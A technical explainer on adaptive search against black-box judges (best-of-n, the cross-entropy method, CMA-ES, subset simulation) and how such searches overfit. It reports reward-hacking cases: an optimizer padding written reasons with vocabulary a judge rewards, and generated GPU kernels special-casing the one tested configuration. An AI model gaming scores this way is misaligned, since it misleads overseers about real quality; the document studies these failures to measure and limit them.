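# Adaptive search against black-box judges: cross-entropy and evolutionary methods, and how they overfit

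## Searching for outputs that a judge scores highly

Adaptive search against a black-box judge is a way to improve a prompt, a program or an image when the only guidance is a score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an example from a contract-review system that ran in production. A language model reads a clause, decides whether it breaks company policy and gives a reason. A second model compares that reason with a human reviewer's and passes or fails it. An optimizer, also a language model, uses a diagnosis of the failures to draft a change to the first model's instructions. The system applies the change, reruns the cases and keeps the new version if the pass rate does not fall. It then repeats the cycle.

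The *judge* is whatever scores candidates during the search. Here it is a language model, but it could also be a test suite or an image-quality model. Papers on image generation call it a *verifier*. The search maximises the judge's score, called the *proxy score*. *True quality* is what people wanted to measure, in this case whether the system finds the clauses a careful lawyer would object to. Nobody can measure it directly. The best substitute is an independent check, but such checks also have flaws. For a code-quality benchmark in Wahi's report, senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 software directories, and a model tuned to match them labelled the other 39.

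The search draws new candidates from a *proposal distribution*. In the contract system, this distribution covers the edits the optimizer might write, given the current instructions and the diagnosed failures. The *incumbent* is the version a new candidate has to beat.

A *blind spot* is a region of candidates where the proxy score is high but true quality is not. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a judge that gave a backend service four out of five for robustness and praised its naming, although the code allocated memory in a busy loop and never released it. A human expert gave the service one out of five. Some judge errors don't harm a search. Wahi points out that a judge that adds the same constant to every score still ranks the candidates correctly. But when the error is larger for some candidates than for others, selecting for high scores also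 selects for large errors. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest of many estimates of an item's worth tends to be too high. *Overfitting to the judge* is a rise in proxy score without a matching rise in true quality.

### Why the search works from scores alone

A gradient would make the search easier, since it gives the direction in which a small change to the candidate raises the score fastest. But text is discrete, so it can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Code is discrete too, and the judge must also compile and run it, so a one-character edit may change nothing or break the build. Commercial models are offered through interfaces that return text or a number, but not the computation that produced it. Even when the judge's internals are open,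 a pass/fail verdict gives no useful gradient, because the score is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the boundary.

In image generation, a search can treat a judge as a black box even when the judge could supply gradients. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from a tensor of random numbers and removing noise step by step. Many of the judges that score these pictures are neural networks, so gradients are available. But the search varies the starting noise, so a gradient has to travel back through the entire sampling process. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used 250 evaluations of the diffusion model's network per image in its main ImageNet experiments, and describes going back through the sampler as typically prohibitive in time and memory. When Ma, Tong and colleagues tried gradients on ImageNet, they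 found no significant advantage over a search that used only scores.

### Best-of-n, the baseline

The simplest search method, *best-of-n* or *independent sampling*, does not adapt. It draws n candidates from a fixed distribution and returns the one with the highest proxy score. It is a strong baseline. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which it matched or beat reinforcement learning on the trade-off between winning comparisons and staying close to the original model.

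The usual measure of closeness is the *KL divergence*. For each output that the selection might return, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the selection has made it, then average over the outputs returned. Zero means that nothing has changed, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n, measured from the base distribution that supplied the samples,

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

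The formula can be derived by replacing each output with its rank u, the fraction of the base distribution that scores no higher. If scores vary continuously, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base distribution, while the largest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. That density is the factor by which selection changes the likelihood of rank u. The divergence is the average of its logarithm under the new density, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u is −1/n. Real generators have a finite number of outputs, so each output covers an interval of ranks. Grouping ranks together cannot increase the divergence between two distributions, so the true divergence is at most the formula's value. Much of the literature had treated the formula as exact until Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound.

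Picking the best of n samples moves the output away from the generator's ordinary behaviour slowly as n grows. The bound on this divergence is 0.64 nats for 4 samples, 1.84 for 16 and 5.91 for 1,000, and drawing ten times as many samples never adds more than 2.3 nats. The bound can also be very loose. If a generator has two equally likely outputs and one scores higher, selection can at most return the better one every time, a divergence of log 2 or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close when the same output rarely appears twice among the n samples, which is plausible for long free text but not for answers to a question like the capital of France. Beirami and colleagues also show that the judge scores the selected output above a fresh sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, because the fresh sample has one chance in n + 1 of being the best of all n + 1.

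Selection can make any output at most n times as likely as it was. If a generator enters some blind spot once in a million samples, a run with n = 1,000 will hit it at most one time in a thousand. But a common blind spot takes hardly any search to find, so a small divergence is no evidence that the output is good. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, one of which the judge scores at 1 and the others at 0. The average overestimate starts at 0.33. Shifting probability toward one of the correctly scored outputs by 0.28 nats lowers it to 0.15, while a shift of only 0.013 nats toward the overrated output raises it to 0.40. The direction of the shift matters more here than its size, which is one reason true quality can rise, fall, or do one and then the other as n grows.

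### The four steps of an adaptive search

An *adaptive search* changes its proposal distribution in response to earlier scores. It repeats four steps:

1. Propose: draw one or more candidates from the current proposal distribution.
2. Score: send each candidate to the judge and record the proxy score.
3. Select: keep the best, either a single incumbent or an *elite set*, the top-scoring fraction of the round.
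4. Update: shift the proposal distribution toward the survivors, and return to the first step.

Best-of-n goes through the first three steps once and stops. The update allows later candidates that the original distribution would almost never have produced, and the best-of-n bound no longer covers the whole search. After an optimizer revises a prompt, the bound still holds relative to the revised prompt's outputs. Wahi notes that it does not carry over to the original prompt, and that the divergences of successive stages cannot simply be added, because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

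The steps look different for different kinds of candidate:

| Candidate | Propose | Score | Select | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector of numbers | Draw a batch from a Gaussian distribution | Evaluate a function at each point | Top fraction of the batch | Refit the Gaussian's mean and spread to the elite set |
| Prompt | A language model rewrites a current prompt | Run the task under the new prompt and grade the answers | One incumbent or a small population | Put the surviving prompts, often with failed cases, into the next request |
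| Program | A language model revises the current code | Compile, test and time it | The higher-scoring version | Put the incumbent code and the latest measurements into the next request |
| Noise tensor | Sample points near the current one | Generate the images and score them | Highest-scoring neighbour | Make that neighbour the centre of the next round |

A search over vectors updates the parameters of an explicit formula for the proposal distribution, but a search driven by a language model has no such formula. *EvoX* (2026) describes these language-model searches in general as a database of every candidate evaluated so far and a strategy that determines what goes from the database into the next request. The model's weights can stay fixed, since the proposal distribution changes with the text of the request. Many hosted models do not expose the probabilities of their outputs, so it is often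 impossible to measure how far the distribution has moved.

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, ran the program version on GPU kernels, the small routines that graphics chips execute. In each round, a language model received the task specification, the best kernel so far and feedback from the previous attempt, including compiler messages and the speed at each tested configuration. It returned one revised kernel. The harness set the revised kernel's score to zero if any result was wrong, and otherwise scored it on speed. The revised kernel replaced the best one only if it scored higher.

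Prompt searches often keep several candidates at once. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) uses a population of ten prompts over thirty generations. A fixed model, gpt-4o-mini, follows each prompt on an evaluation set. For dialogue summaries, the score is ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. These scores guide the search, so the evaluation set is not held-out in the strict sense, although the paper calls it that. A strict *held-out check* uses cases, or a judge, from which the search never receives feedback.

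For noise tensors, Ma and colleagues compare best-of-n, which they call random search, with a local search that moves a fixed distance each round. They introduced the local search because they expected small steps to overfit less to the judge than sampling from the whole noise space. Adaptive search is not necessarily more aggressive than best-of-n.

### Judge error and test-case overfitting

In most of these systems the proxy score is an average over a finite set of test cases. Suppose that the judge's scores and true quality share a scale. The amount by which the measured score exceeds true quality then splits into two parts:

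- the judge's average on the test cases minus the average the same judge would give over all cases of that kind;
- the judge's average over all cases minus true quality over all cases.

A search raises the first part by fitting chance features of the test cases and the second by exploiting a systematic error of the judge.

Testing on more cases does not remove a judge's systematic error. In one of Wahi's loops, the optimizer padded the written reasons with vocabulary that the judge rewarded. The pass rate jumped, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects than before. Testing on a thousand new contracts with the same judge would have shown the same false gain.

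Test-case overfitting can occur even when the scoring rule makes no mistakes. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type and solving school mathematics problems. The loop kept the best of four rewrites whenever it scored above the current instructions, and Hu and Tang tested the final instructions on 600 held-out items. With 16 selection items, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on the held-out ones. With 256 selection items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. One item out of 16 counts for more than six points, so a rewrite that gets a single extra answer right by luck can displace a better one.

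Programs can overfit the specific cases they are tested on. In Gallego's experiments, 16 of 53 kernels that beat their starting point on the measured configurations failed to carry the gain over to an unmeasured one. One winner contained a special branch for the only polynomial degree the tests used. It ran about eight times as fast as the original on that degree but slower on another. Two of the 16 failures are not evidence of overfitting, because the unmeasured configuration was already running at the hardware's limit and left no room for a gain. However, the count excludes four others that passed only because the task specification had disclosed the supposedly hidden configuration.

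Reusing test cases does not always do this much damage. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reports gaps of only 0.0 to 1.9 percentage points between validation and holdout scores on five classification datasets when a research agent learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best score. Its tasks differ too much from Hu and Tang's for the comparison to isolate the effect of the sparser feedback.

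Both failures can occur in a single run. The contract system's policy suites held fewer than twenty cases each, and a language model graded the reasons. If a rewrite gains three passes on such a suite, two from vocabulary the judge overrates and one from a rule that happens to fit a single odd clause, the pass rate doesn't distinguish between these causes. Testing the rewrite on new clauses with the same judge would expose the rule but not the vocabulary trick. Having a second judge grade the old clauses could expose the trick but would probably miss the rule. The second judge also helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's, and two language models may well overrate the same phrases.

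## The cross-entropy method and evolution strategies, step by step

Searches over vectors of numbers are the easiest to follow from round to round, and the *cross-entropy method* is one of the simplest. Reuven Rubinstein, an operations researcher, published the first version in 1997 as a way to estimate very small probabilities, and extended it to optimisation in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Combinatorial and Continuous Optimization* (1999).

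### Rubinstein's rare-event problem

De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, illustrate the method's original problem with a network of five links between two points, A and B. The length of each link is drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean between 0.1 and 0.4. The task is to estimate the probability, about 1 in 75,000, that the shortest route from A to B is longer than 2. Plain simulation draws random lengths and counts how often this happens, which is almost never. In the tutorial, ten million draws gave an estimate with a relative error of 16.5%, and reducing the error to 3% took a hundred million.

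*Importance sampling* draws from a different distribution that makes the rare event common. To correct for the change, it weights each draw by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. Choosing the new distribution is difficult because there is little to learn from when hardly any draws reach the event.

Rubinstein's method raises the threshold in stages. The first round draws 1,000 sets of lengths and sets the threshold to keep the 10% whose shortest routes are longest. The method then refits the mean length of each link to the sets it kept, using the correction weights, and draws again. In the tutorial's run, the threshold started at 0.575 and rose to 1.03, 1.50, 1.92 and finally 2. By then the means of the first two links had grown about sevenfold and fivefold, while the third had barely changed, so the fitted means also showed which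 links matter. A final 100,000 draws from the fitted distribution gave a relative error of 3%, for about 105,000 draws in total.

Optimisation fits the same scheme, because a candidate with a nearly maximal score is a rare event under most starting distributions. However, the score threshold now has no fixed final value and keeps rising for as long as the scores do. The method also drops the correction weights, because the starting distribution is now an arbitrary choice and there is no probability to estimate under it.

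### The optimisation algorithm

Each round of the cross-entropy method goes as follows:

1. Draw N candidates from the current proposal distribution and score them.
2. Set a threshold γ at the score that the top fraction ρ of the candidates reach. The candidates at or above γ form the elite set.
3. Refit the distribution to the elite set by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the parameters that make the elite candidates as probable as possible.
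4. Smooth the change: the new parameters are α times the refitted ones plus (1 − α) times the old ones.
5. Return to the first step, unless the threshold has stopped rising or the distribution has become very narrow.

For a Gaussian, the maximum-likelihood refit uses the mean and variance of the elite set. *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2025) applies the method to control problems. It gives the best 10 of 100 candidates as an example of an elite set, and its algorithm returns the best candidate from the last elite set.

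The method also works on discrete candidates. De Boer and colleagues hide a string of ten bits, 1111100000, from the search and score each guess by its number of correct bits. The proposal distribution is a list of ten probabilities, each the chance that a given position is 1, and all start at one half. The refit sets each probability to the share of elite strings with a 1 in that position. With 50 guesses a round and ρ = 0.1, the threshold rose from 7 to 9 to 10, and after three rounds the search drew only the right answer.

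This example also shows why the method includes step 4. The elite set held about five strings, and after the first round four of the ten probabilities were already exactly 0 or 1. All four happened to be right, but without smoothing a wrong one would have been permanent, because every later string would have the same bit and refitting could not change it. A position can freeze even if it doesn't affect the score, since five random strings agree on an irrelevant bit one time in 16. De Boer and colleagues report the best results with α between 0.4 and 0.9. At α = 0.7, a probability that starts at one half and refits to 0 becomes 0.15 instead, so later strings can still have a 1 in that position and the probability can rise again.

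The number of candidates has to grow with the number of parameters. De Boer and colleagues recommend five to ten candidates per round for each parameter in problems like the bit string. In one of their larger tests, the search had to divide 400 nodes into two groups so that the links between the groups had the greatest total weight. With 1,000 candidates per round, it first found the optimum in round 19. The threshold rose by only 0.25% between the first round and the fourth, and the probabilities barely moved closer to the right answer in the first three rounds. So a flat score early in a run does not show that the search has failed.

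### Why the refit minimises cross-entropy

Write f(x; u) for the current proposal distribution, with parameters u, and S(x) for the proxy score. Let ℓ be the probability that a fresh draw scores at least γ. The ideal next distribution is the current one conditioned on a high score:

g\*(x) = f(x; u)/ℓ if S(x) ≥ γ, and 0 otherwise.

This distribution usually has no convenient formula, so the method looks for the closest member f(x; v) of the family it started with. "Closest" means the smallest KL divergence from f(x; v) to g\*, which is

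KL = E[log g\*(X)] − E[log f(X; v)], with X drawn from g\*.

The first term does not depend on v. The second, −E[log f(X; v)], is the *cross-entropy*, so minimising it over v also minimises the divergence. We can't compute this expectation exactly, but the elite candidates are a sample from g\*, so we can estimate it by averaging −log f(x; v) over the elite set. The v that minimises this average also maximises the product of the f(x; v), which makes it the maximum-likelihood fit to the elite set.

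If the family contained g\*, the refit would lose nothing apart from sampling error, and three rounds at ρ = 0.1 would produce the starting distribution conditioned on its top thousandth. But a Gaussian can't take that shape. The top tenth of a Gaussian has a sharp lower edge and a long upper tail, and the refit replaces it with a symmetric Gaussian that has the same mean and variance but a much thinner upper tail.

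### How a search can stall

A one-dimensional example shows how much this matters. The first candidates are drawn from N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each candidate's score is its value x, so higher is always better and there is no maximum. The example uses ρ = 0.1, no smoothing, and enough candidates to make sampling error negligible. The top tenth of any Gaussian has a mean 1.755 standard deviations above the original mean and a standard deviation 0.411 times the original.

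| Rounds completed | Mean, refitted spread | Standard deviation | Mean, standard deviation held at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.755 | 0.411 | 1.755 |
| 2 | 2.48 | 0.169 | 3.51 |
| 3 | 2.77 | 0.070 | 5.27 |
| 4 | 2.90 | 0.029 | 7.02 |

Each step is 0.411 times as long as the one before, so the mean can never get past 1.755/(1 − 0.411), or about 2.98. The best of 450 independent draws from the starting distribution averages about 3.0. If the standard deviation is instead held at 1, the mean passes 7 after four rounds. Only about one draw in 800 billion from the starting distribution exceeds 7.

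The point 2.98 starts 2.98 standard deviations above the mean, and it is still 2.98 standard deviations above the mean after every refit. The first refit, for example, moves the mean to 1.755 and the standard deviation to 0.411, and (2.98 − 1.755)/0.411 = 2.98. The chance that a draw beats 2.98 therefore stays at about 1 in 700, while draws above any higher threshold become rarer with each round. The first refit lowers the share of draws above 3 from 0.135% to 0.123%. Adaptation that doesn't preserve spread can end up no better than sampling from the original distribution.

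The usual warning signs don't help here. The threshold also converges to 2.98, so this run would count as a success under a rule that stops when the threshold no longer rises. De Boer and colleagues acknowledge that when their method stops, the result may not even be a local optimum. KL divergence from the starting distribution is misleading too. It reaches about 6 nats after three rounds and then grows by about 0.9 nats a round indefinitely, almost entirely because the distribution keeps narrowing, while the mean hardly moves.

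Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, describes the same effect in a two-dimensional example where the score rises steadily along a diagonal and 50 of 150 candidates are selected. The refit shrinks the variance geometrically in the direction the search should be moving. Hansen adds that the problem can be minor with large populations and a wide initial distribution. The shrinking is useful when the maximum starts well inside the cloud of candidates, because the search then has to close in on it.

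In *The Cross-Entropy Method for Continuous Multi-extremal Optimization*, Kroese, Porotsky and Rubinstein give an example where this works. Their function has a peak of height 1 at x = 2 and a lower one, of height 0.8, near x = −2. The search starts with mean −6 and standard deviation 100, draws 100 candidates a round and keeps the best 10. It settles on the higher peak. With a fallible judge, however, the higher peak could be a blind spot and the lower one real quality, and the same run would then end in the blind spot.

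### Keeping the spread

Smoothing is the first remedy, but a constant α may not prevent the stall. In the Gaussian example, applying the same α to the mean and the standard deviation shortens each step of the mean and slows the shrinking of the standard deviation by the same factor, so the search still stalls at 2.98, but later. Kroese and colleagues saw this kind of failure on the ten-dimensional Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a long curved valley and a minimum of 0. With a constant α of 0.8, the search got stuck near 7.5, and repeated runs got stuck at other values.

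Their solution is *dynamic smoothing*, which gives the refit less weight each round when updating the spread. The weight in round t is β − β(1 − 1/t)^q. With β = 0.7 and q = 5, it falls from 0.70 in the first round to 0.29 in the tenth. The spread then shrinks at a polynomial rate instead of an exponential one. In the Gaussian example, using dynamic smoothing for the standard deviation and α = 0.8 for the mean brings the mean to about 3.8 after ten rounds. The mean still levels off eventually, a little above 4.

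A *variance floor* is a cruder method that sets a minimum standard deviation and uses it whenever the refitted value is smaller. With a floor of 0.5, the mean in the example climbs by at least 0.88 every round, so it never stalls. Near a real maximum, however, the floor keeps candidates scattered, and most of them miss. Choosing a floor therefore requires some idea of how finely the score varies.

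A wider spread also takes the search further into regions where the judge is wrong. Suppose the score x matches true quality up to 5 and is unrelated to it beyond that. The search with a collapsing spread stalls before it reaches 5, while the search with a constant spread is past 5 after three rounds. Stalling can happen to keep a search away from the judge's errors, but it also keeps the search from finding real improvements.

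### CMA-ES

An *evolution strategy* is a search that draws random variations around a current point or mean, ranks them and moves toward the best. The boundary with the cross-entropy method is thin, and *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (2020) treats the cross-entropy method as one of them. The best-known evolution strategy for continuous problems is CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It draws each candidate as

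x = m + σ · N(0, C),

where m is the mean, σ is an overall step size and C is a covariance matrix, which says how far the candidates spread in each direction and which coordinates vary together. Each of the three has its own update.

The new mean is a weighted average of the better candidates, typically the top half, with more weight on the higher ranks.

CMA-ES measures the elite candidates' spread around the old mean, whereas the cross-entropy refit measures it around their new mean. Hansen calls this the most important difference between the two covariance estimates, because CMA-ES thereby estimates the steps that led to success. In the Gaussian example, the top tenth lies on average 1.755 above the old mean, and the root-mean-square distance from that mean is 1.80. Using that distance as the next standard deviation would increase the spread by 80% a round, while the ordinary refit cuts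 it by 59%. On a steadily rising score, with equal weights, the CMA-ES estimate grows whenever the search selects fewer than half of the candidates.

One small round of candidates can't determine a whole matrix. In 100 dimensions, C has 5,050 separate entries. CMA-ES therefore mixes a little new information into the old matrix each time:

C ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ) C + c_μ Σ wᵢ yᵢyᵢᵀ + c₁ p pᵀ.

Here yᵢ is the step from the old mean to the i-th best candidate, divided by σ, and wᵢ is its weight. Hansen's full version also gives negative weights to the worst candidates, so that C shrinks along unsuccessful directions. The vector p is the *evolution path*, a fading sum of the mean's recent moves. It is needed because a step and its exact opposite contribute the same matrix yyᵀ, which loses the step's sign. In the path, opposite moves cancel and repeated moves in one direction add up. If good candidates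 keep appearing along a diagonal, C stretches along that diagonal.

The learning rates are small. Hansen suggests about 2/n² for c₁ in n dimensions, and for c_μ about μ_eff/n², where μ_eff is the effective number of candidates behind each new mean. With n = 100 and μ_eff = 5, the matrix takes some 1,400 rounds to replace 63% of its information. That is far too slow to control the overall scale of the search, which is why σ has a separate rule. CMA-ES keeps a second path, rescaled so that its expected length doesn't depend on its direction, and compares its length with what random selection would produce:

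σ ← σ · exp[(c/d) · (length of path / expected length − 1)].

The constants c and d set how fast σ reacts. If the path is longer than expected, successive moves point in similar directions, and σ grows so that the search can cover the same distance in fewer steps. If the path is shorter than expected, the moves have been cancelling each other out, and σ shrinks. When the score is x itself, every move points upward, so the path is long and σ grows, whereas the plain cross-entropy refit narrows the distribution. Hansen says that this control prevents premature convergence but that the search can still end in a local optimum.

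Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues (2011), in *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms*, derive versions of both methods from a single principle. Each update moves the distribution in the direction that most improves the selected scores for a given small KL divergence. CMA-ES takes modest steps, and the cross-entropy method is the special case with a very large step. They argue that small steps lose as little diversity as possible, provided the initial distribution is diverse.

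### Ranks instead of scores

All of these searches use the judge's scores only to sort the candidates. Applying a strictly increasing function to S(x), such as a cube or a logarithm, leaves the elite set and the refit unchanged. Two judges that rank candidates in the same order therefore produce the same search, even if one grades from 1 to 10 and the other from 0 to 1,000. Ollivier and colleagues treat this as a design principle because performance on one function then carries over to every function with the same ordering.

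Weighting all elite candidates equally also limits the effect of a single outlier. If the judge gives one candidate 1,000 and the others about 5, that candidate still counts for only a tenth of an elite set of ten. De Boer and colleagues describe a variant that weights each elite candidate by its score, so the refit in this example would depend almost entirely on the outlier. They found that this variant can speed up the search, but that raising the scores to high powers leads more easily to local optima.

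Ranking candidates by score doesn't help when the judge has a blind spot that puts bad candidates ahead of good ones. If candidates similar to a bad one also score highly, the next round will contain more of them. Ranking also protects only against order-preserving rescaling of the final score. When the judge averages over test cases, rescaling the scores on individual cases can change the order of candidates. For example, scores of 0 and 10 have a lower average than 6 and 6, but their squares have a higher average.

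Coarse scores cause a different problem. Suppose a judge gives grades from 1 to 5, and 30% of the candidates in a round get a 5. The threshold is then 5, and under De Boer and colleagues' definition all 30% enter the elite set. If every candidate gets the same grade, the whole round is elite and the scores provide no direction for the refit.

### One incumbent or a whole population

A search doesn't need a formula for its proposal distribution. The *(1+1) loop* keeps a single incumbent and each round makes and scores one changed copy of it, called a *mutation*. If the copy scores higher, it replaces the incumbent. The proposal distribution is whatever mutation can produce from the current incumbent, so it changes when the incumbent does. Gallego's kernel search has this form, with a language model writing the mutations.

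When candidates are numbers, the usual mutation adds Gaussian noise. If the score is x and the noise has standard deviation 1, half of the mutated copies are improvements, and the incumbent gains 0.40 per judge call on average. The search never stalls, because nothing shrinks the noise. But fixed noise is inefficient near a maximum, so practical versions adjust its size, commonly increasing it when more than about a fifth of the copies succeed and decreasing it otherwise. Igel, Suttorp and Hansen added an adaptive covariance matrix to the loop in a paper that *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026) cites. Some searches also restrict the mutation. For example, a search over the starting noise of a diffusion model has to keep it plausible as Gaussian noise.

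*Genetic algorithms* keep a population, choose parents from it with a preference for high scores, combine parts of two parents by *crossover*, and then mutate the result. Crossover can preserve combinations that a simple refit breaks up. For example, if the hidden string is again 1111100000, the parents 1111101011 and 0100100000 each have seven positions right. Joining the first five bits of the first parent to the last five bits of the second gives the exact answer, and so does cutting after the fourth or sixth position instead. A cross-entropy refit to the same two parents treats each position separately, so it loses the information that the first parent's good bits occurred together. It fixes the four positions where the parents agree and sets the probability of a 1 at each of the other six to one half, so a new draw is right one time in 64.

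This advantage depends on the order of the positions. If the useful bits were scattered along the string, a single cut would rarely collect them. De Boer and colleagues also complain that a genetic algorithm needs an encoding designed for the problem, and that its mutation rate, crossover rate and population size all seem critical. The cross-entropy update follows from the choice of distribution, although choosing the distribution can take as much skill.

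### When the judge is noisy

Many judges give different scores to the same candidate on different calls. A language model may sample its verdict, and a program's speed varies from run to run. Some of the highest scores therefore come from lucky calls, as in the winner's curse.

Suppose the candidates' long-run average scores follow N(0, 1) and each call to the judge adds independent N(0, 1) noise. If each candidate is scored once, the recorded scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the top tenth averages 1.755 × √2, or 2.48. Noise accounts for half the variance, so half of that 2.48 is luck, and the same elite candidates would average 1.24 if scored again.

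The gap between the elite set's recorded score and its expected score on a second call widens as the search narrows. After a refit to this elite set, the candidates' averages have mean 1.24 and standard deviation 0.76, but the noise is as large as before. The next elite set has a mean recorded score of 3.45 and would score 2.06 on a second call, so the gap grows from 1.24 to 1.39. As the spread of the candidates' averages shrinks toward zero, the gap approaches 1.755 and selection depends almost entirely on noise.

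Re-scoring the elite set gives an unbiased estimate of those candidates' average score, as long as the estimate uses only the new scores. Averaging the old and new scores would remove only half of the upward bias from selection. If the search then picks the candidate with the highest new score, that score is again too high, so the final reported score should come from another call to the judge.

Noise distorts the fitted distribution less than it distorts the reported score, because the refit averages over the whole elite set. *Simulation optimization* (2017), a review of such methods, says that the cross-entropy method can handle noisy scores but warns that it may need many new samples in every round. De Boer and colleagues used it to find a route through a 20-by-20 maze in which both the moves and their costs were partly random. With 1,000 trial routes a round and the best 3% as the elite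 set, the method reached the goal within five to ten rounds.

A small elite set can make the search converge even when the scores are pure noise and the elite set is just a random subset of the candidates. Kroese and colleagues' formula for the refitted variance divides by the size of the elite set, so with a random set of ten, the result is 10% too low on average. Without smoothing, the expected variance falls to 12% of its starting value after twenty rounds. The search has then closed in on an arbitrary point with a high recorded score, so convergence alone does not show that it has found a good candidate. Hansen designed CMA-ES so that under random selection its mean, its covariance matrix and the logarithm of its step size stay the same on average, though he notes that its step-size rule still fails to find good values when the noise is very strong.

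The (1+1) loop keeps the incumbent's old score, so an incumbent that scored too high by luck can block better candidates. Suppose the incumbent's score was 2 points too high. A new candidate whose average score is 1 point better will replace it only if its own score is more than 1 point too high, which happens 16% of the time. If the loop rescores the incumbent for each comparison, the better candidate wins 76% of the time, but the loop needs twice as many judge calls. CMA-ES and the cross-entropy method avoid the problem because, in their standard forms, they discard every candidate at the end of the round and keep only the distribution.

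Re-scoring corrects only errors that vary from one call to the next. A language model that returns the same verdict each time will repeat its mistake, and a test suite with the same twenty cases will give the same high score to a candidate that happens to fit them. In both cases the second score matches the first, but the match is not evidence that the score is right.

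## Why adaptive search needs fewer judge calls, and when it does not

The main argument for adaptive search is that it can reach rare regions of candidates with far fewer judge calls than independent sampling. If one draw from the starting distribution lands in a region with probability p, independent sampling takes 1/p draws on average to hit it, and about 3/p draws for a 95% chance of a hit. For p = 10⁻⁶, the average is a million judge calls. If scores rise on the way to the region, an adaptive search can in principle get there in about 600. The arithmetic is the same whether the region is a blind spot in the judge or a set of real improvements.

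### Reaching a rare region in stages

The argument comes from *subset simulation*, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published in 2001 as a way to estimate how often structures such as tall buildings and bridges fail. Zuev's *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) derives it step by step. A structure fails when a response such as roof displacement exceeds a critical value. As in Rubinstein's network problem, plain simulation needs many runs. If the failure probability is 10⁻⁴, estimating it with a relative error of 10% takes a million simulations.

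Subset simulation defines a series of milder events F₁, F₂, …, F_L, each containing the next, with the failure F inside the last one. The failure probability is then a product:

P(F) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(F | F_L).

Each factor is much larger than the product, so a fairly small sample is enough to estimate each one. As in Rubinstein's method, the top tenth of each batch sets the next threshold, which here defines the next event. But each new batch comes from the original distribution conditioned on the latest event, rather than a refitted one. After k rounds, the survivors come from the top 10⁻ᵏ of the original distribution.

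In a search, the proxy score takes the place of the response. With 100 candidates a round, six rounds and 600 judge calls reach the top millionth. In general, keeping a fraction ρ of N candidates each round costs

N · log(1/p) / log(1/ρ)

judge calls. This grows with the logarithm of 1/p, while the cost of independent sampling grows with 1/p itself.

In one of Zuev's examples, the structure fails when the sum of two standard Gaussian variables exceeds 9, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. With 1,000 samples per level, subset simulation used 9,100 evaluations and estimated the probability at 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰. Plain simulation with 9,100 draws would almost certainly produce no failures. Zuev also ran a version with 1,000 variables and 3,000 samples per level. In one run, the first six batches contained no failures, so only responses on the safe side of the critical value could guide the search.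 The next four batches contained 3, 6, 59 and 582 failures.

The choice of ρ, the fraction of candidates kept each round, involves a trade-off. If each round ends with ten survivors, a search that keeps the top hundredth reaches the top millionth in three rounds of 1,000 calls, and one that keeps the top half gets there in 20 rounds of 20. The second search uses 400 calls instead of 3,000, but it updates the proposal distribution 20 times, and each update can add error. Zuev reports that 0.1 is close to optimal for estimating probabilities, and *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3.

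### How far each method moves from the generator

Conditioning on a region of probability p makes every output in it 1/p times as likely, so the KL divergence is log(1/p), or 13.8 nats for p = 10⁻⁶. Best-of-600 uses the same number of judge calls, but its divergence is at most log 600 − 599/600, or 5.4 nats. The best-of-n bound doesn't reach 13.8 nats until n is about 2.7 million.

| Base probability of the region | Average independent draws to hit it | Calls in the ideal staged search | KL after conditioning on the region (nats) | KL bound for best-of-n with as many calls as the staged search |
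|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 200 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | 600 | 13.8 | 5.4 |
| 1 in a billion | 1,000,000,000 | 900 | 20.7 | 5.8 |

Each round of the staged search adds 2.3 nats for another 100 calls. Independent sampling has to multiply its total number of calls by ten for about the same gain. A limit on judge calls therefore keeps best-of-n fairly close to the original generator, but it may not keep an adaptive search close. For a region as common as 1 in 100, however, the staged search needs more calls than independent sampling.

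### What the calculation idealises

These figures assume that each update reproduces the conditional distribution exactly. Subset simulation comes close by making new samples from the survivors. It changes each coordinate of a survivor slightly, and accepts or rejects each change so that the samples keep following the original distribution. If the changed sample falls below the current threshold, the method discards it and counts the old sample again. The method needs a formula for the original probability density, which a search over a language model's outputs often lacks.

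Samples generated this way resemble their parents, so they carry less information than independent ones. In Zuev's 1,000-variable example, the estimates from 100 runs had a relative standard deviation of 0.74, compared with about 0.17 if all the samples within each level had been independent. The resemblance therefore increased the variance almost twentyfold, although the method still needed far less computation than plain simulation. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) notes that most theoretical results on such algorithms concern idealised variants.

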